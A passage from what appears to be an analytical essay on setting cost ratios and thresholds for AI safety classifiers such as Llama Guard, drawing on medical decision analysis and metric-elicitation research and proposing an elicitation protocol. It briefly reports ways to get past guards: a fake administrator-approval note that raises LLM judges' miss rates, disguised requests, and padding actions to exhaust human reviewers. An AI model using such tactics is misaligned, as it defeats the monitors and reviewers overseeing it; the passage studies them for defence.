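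Even examples of violations are scarce. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested 23 models as judges on AgentDojo and tried to set each threshold so that the judge would miss at most 5% of violations. Half of the data contained too few violations to guarantee this, so the procedure set every judge to block everything. When the limit was 10%, one of the better judges missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

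A threshold also needs a score that works as a probability. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares the probabilities that Llama Guard gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and counts a conversation as unsafe if "unsafe" has at least half of the total. If that share were a calibrated probability of harm, a 50% cut-off would mean that missing a violation is no worse than one false block. But the share is the probability of a word, so a developer can't simply replace the 50% cut-off with an elicited threshold of 0.01%.

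If a classifier's scores contain little information, even a sensible cost ratio leads to a useless policy. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, a fixed rule based on assumed costs referred every ticket to a human in seven of the setups that used prompted language models, because the models' stated confidence was too poor a predictor of whether they were right.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes a guardrail that gives calibrated probabilities of harm. It would withhold an answer if giving it raised the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. The theory doesn't determine the overall safety threshold, so someone would still have to choose it. A limit on the increase in log-odds also doesn't correspond to a fixed cost ratio. A rule that allows the odds to double would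 permit the probability of harm to rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 1% to about 2%. The second increase adds nearly 10,000 times as much expected harm, though the answer may be no more useful to the user.

Unlike diseases, attackers can respond to the threshold a developer sets. The share of violations may jump when someone publishes a way around the safeguards, and attackers can disguise their requests. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, adding one short note claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Llama Guard was not among them. If such a note raised its miss rate from 15% to 55%, the range of cost ratios at which it is useful, at one violation per 100,000, would shrink from 10,600–607,000 to 20,000–165,000.

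Attackers can also exploit human review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated reviewers who became less careful as their workload grew. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to them, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting a malicious one approved. When it referred 26%, that chance stayed at zero until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. A low threshold for review can therefore let more attacks through, even if each review is cheap.

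Blocking also changes what an AI agent does next, so the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of the harm blocking causes. *What Can Be Enforced?* includes 949 trials of an agent under attack. A strict guard cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. That is about 70 fewer completed tasks for 41 fewer successful attacks, or 1.7 tasks lost per attack prevented. Attackers were present in every trial, so this ratio would be far higher in ordinary use. Respondents can judge lost tasks more easily than blocked actions, some of which the agent would work around.

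Violations also differ in severity far more than cases of one disease usually do. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 violations are each as bad as 1,000 false blocks and the other 10 are each as bad as 1 million. The average is about 11,000, just above Llama Guard's lower limit of 10,600. If the 850 violations that Llama Guard catches include the 10 worst, it prevents as much harm as about 10.8 million false blocks would do, which is more than the harm from the 9 million it causes. If they include none of the 10, it prevents only as much harm as 850,000 false blocks would do, and the developer would do better without it.

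Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, examined when an average ratio stops working. They simulated a company with a few very large customers and tried to predict which customers would leave. Rankings based on average costs usually stayed close to rankings based on the true costs, but became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. A safety classifier has the same problem if a few catastrophic requests account for most of the possible harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a cost of 5 for letting an agent take an action that needed approval and 50 for one that should have been blocked. Its author chose both figures, and concedes that a less extreme ratio than 50 to 1 would have weakened the case for referring almost everything.

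The last difference is who bears the harm. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy risks both a needless procedure and a missed cancer, so it makes sense to ask what she would want for herself. With a safety classifier, users and the developer bear the false alarms, while most victims of a miss may be strangers. Users complain and leave as soon as a product blocks too much, which could push a developer's ratio down, while fear of a scandal could push it up. Asking the public doesn't fully solve this. Wernick and colleagues suspect that their respondents tolerated so many false alarms partly because people find it hard to weigh harms to others, although the respondents' unusually high trust in authorities, which is typical of Finns, may also have contributed.

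### Proposals from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have proposed several ways to elicit a ratio, mostly without reference to AI safety. Flores and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that gives equal weight to every threshold within an interval, so experts only have to name the interval's lower and upper limits. Below the lower limit, the harms of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit. Above the upper limit, the threshold would require more certainty than anyone would demand before acting. Flores and colleagues prefer this to methods that require a full probability distribution, because experts can't easily say how spread out their uncertainty is.

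Equal weights become misleading when the limits are far apart. Cost ratios from 10,000 to 1 million correspond to thresholds from 0.01% down to 0.0001%. Weighting these thresholds equally puts half the weight on ratios below about 20,000. Flores and colleagues also derive a version that spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds, which puts half on each side of 100,000. That version suits safety classifiers better, since experts are more likely to be unsure about the order of magnitude than about the third decimal place of a percentage.

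Lombardo and colleagues suggest first asking how many false positives are, on average, as bad as one false negative. They subtract the cost of the correct decision from the cost of each error, so their ratio is the same as the cost ratio in decision curve analysis. Their example is an auditor judging whether a company will go bankrupt. Calling a failing company solvent can make the auditor liable to creditors and shareholders, while calling a solvent company insolvent can cut off its credit. They cite an estimate of about 35 to 1 by Altman, Haldeman and Narayanan (1977), which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.8%, and a range of 10 to 50 by Etheridge, Sriram and Hsu (2000), which corresponds to thresholds of about 2% to 9%. The ratio is much easier to estimate for bankruptcy than for the misuse of AI, because companies fail often and their creditors can add up the losses.

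If nobody can answer the direct question, Lombardo and colleagues propose ranking imaginary classifiers. In their example, 5% of cases are positive, and the respondent ranks five outcomes from worst to best:

1. The classifier flags everything.
2. It gets 60% of both positives and negatives wrong.
3. It flags nothing.
4. It finds every positive but wrongly flags 60% of the negatives.
5. It flags no negatives but misses 60% of the positives.

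Preferring outcome 4 to outcome 3 means that finding all the positives is worth flagging 60% of the negatives. There are 19 negatives for each positive, so the cost ratio is at least 0.6 × 19, or 11.4. Preferring outcome 2 to outcome 1 gives an upper limit of 12.7. Lombardo and colleagues attribute the lower limit to the preference for outcome 5 over outcome 4, but that comparison only shows that the ratio is below 19.

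Such a narrow range looks more precise than the judgements behind it. It also depends on prevalence. If someone gave the same ranking when one case in 1,000 was positive, the ratio would lie between about 600 and 670. At one in 100,000, it would lie between about 60,000 and 67,000. A respondent who thinks in percentages might well give the same ranking each time without noticing that the implied ratio had changed more than 5,000-fold. People can also rank the options for reasons that have little to do with harm. In the example, flagging everything comes last because nobody could respond to so many alarms.

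Comparing two classifiers at a time is simpler. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced a procedure that narrows down a person's ratio through repeated choices. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tried it with ten people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). The participants saw pairs of cancer tests, with the numbers of correct and incorrect results per 100 patients, and chose the test they would prefer their doctor to use. The program halved the range of possible thresholds after each round of comparisons and stopped once the range was narrower than five percentage points.

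The results correspond to cost ratios from 1.8 to 31, with a median of about 6.5. For nine of the ten participants, the elicited ratio predicted at least 13 of 15 further choices. Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare this with, and some of those choices may have been easy to predict. All ten participants said that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to choose between two tests.

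The procedure would need changes for a safety classifier. Its stopping rule prevents it from returning a ratio above about 63 to 1, and results per 100 patients would hide rare violations. An interviewer could instead show counts per 100 million requests and halve the range on a logarithmic scale. If the range started at 1 to 1 million, five rounds would narrow the ratio to within a factor of about 1.5. Ali and colleagues' participants also wanted a description of the consequences of each error at the start and the share of true cases that each test finds, and both are easy to add.

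### A possible protocol

The following steps are inferred from the evidence in medicine and machine learning. Nobody has tested them together, and some may not help.

1. Name the action and what follows it. State whether the system refuses the request, sends it to a weaker model or refers it to a human, how reliable the human is, and how much of the same help an attacker could get elsewhere. Use separate questions for review and refusal.
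2. Divide violations into categories of similar severity and elicit a ratio for each, so that an insult and a recipe for a weapon don't share one.
3. Decide whose harms count. Ask security or biology experts, users whom the system might block and members of the public, and keep their answers separate.
4. Describe one typical false block and one typical violation in each category, including the time or work that the user loses. Show large numbers of false blocks as total hours or abandoned tasks too.
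5. Ask for the largest number of additional false blocks that the respondent would accept to stop one more violation. Start with numbers that are clearly too low and too high, then move inwards by factors of ten. Begin with the low number for half of the respondents and the high number for the rest, in case the order affects the answers.
6. Elicit the ratio again through choices between pairs of systems, with both kinds of error shown as counts.
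7. Show respondents what each of their answers would mean for a year's traffic, point out any contradiction and let them revise. Report the answers from before and after, and the gap between the methods.
8. Publish a range of ratios that covers the groups and methods before anyone sees how the candidate classifiers perform. Anyone who excludes an answer should give a reason.
9. Estimate the false-block rate from ordinary traffic and the miss rate from realistic attacks, including disguised ones. Then draw the decision curves on a logarithmic scale for a low and a high estimate of the prevalence.
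10. Repeat the exercise when the AI system becomes more capable, the action changes or attackers change their behaviour.

A developer can complete the ninth step without calibrated scores by comparing cut-offs directly. Suppose a lower cut-off would raise Llama Guard's catch rate from 85% to 90% and its false-block rate from 9% to 15%. With one violation per 100,000 requests, the change would add about 120,000 false blocks for each additional catch, compared with an average of 10,600 per catch at the current cut-off. Someone with a ratio of 50,000 should therefore use the guardrail but not lower the cut-off. The additional false blocks per catch are so much higher than the average because the borderline requests are much less likely to be violations than the requests already blocked.

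Even if the elicited range is narrow enough, the developer may still need to know how common violations are. If every group's ratio fell between 1,000 and 5,000, the best of the three strategies for all of them would be Llama Guard at one violation per 1,000 requests and blocking nothing at one per 100,000. The developer could not learn which rate applies from more interviews, but could probably learn it by labelling 10,000 randomly chosen requests, which would contain about ten violations at the higher rate and most likely none at the lower rate.
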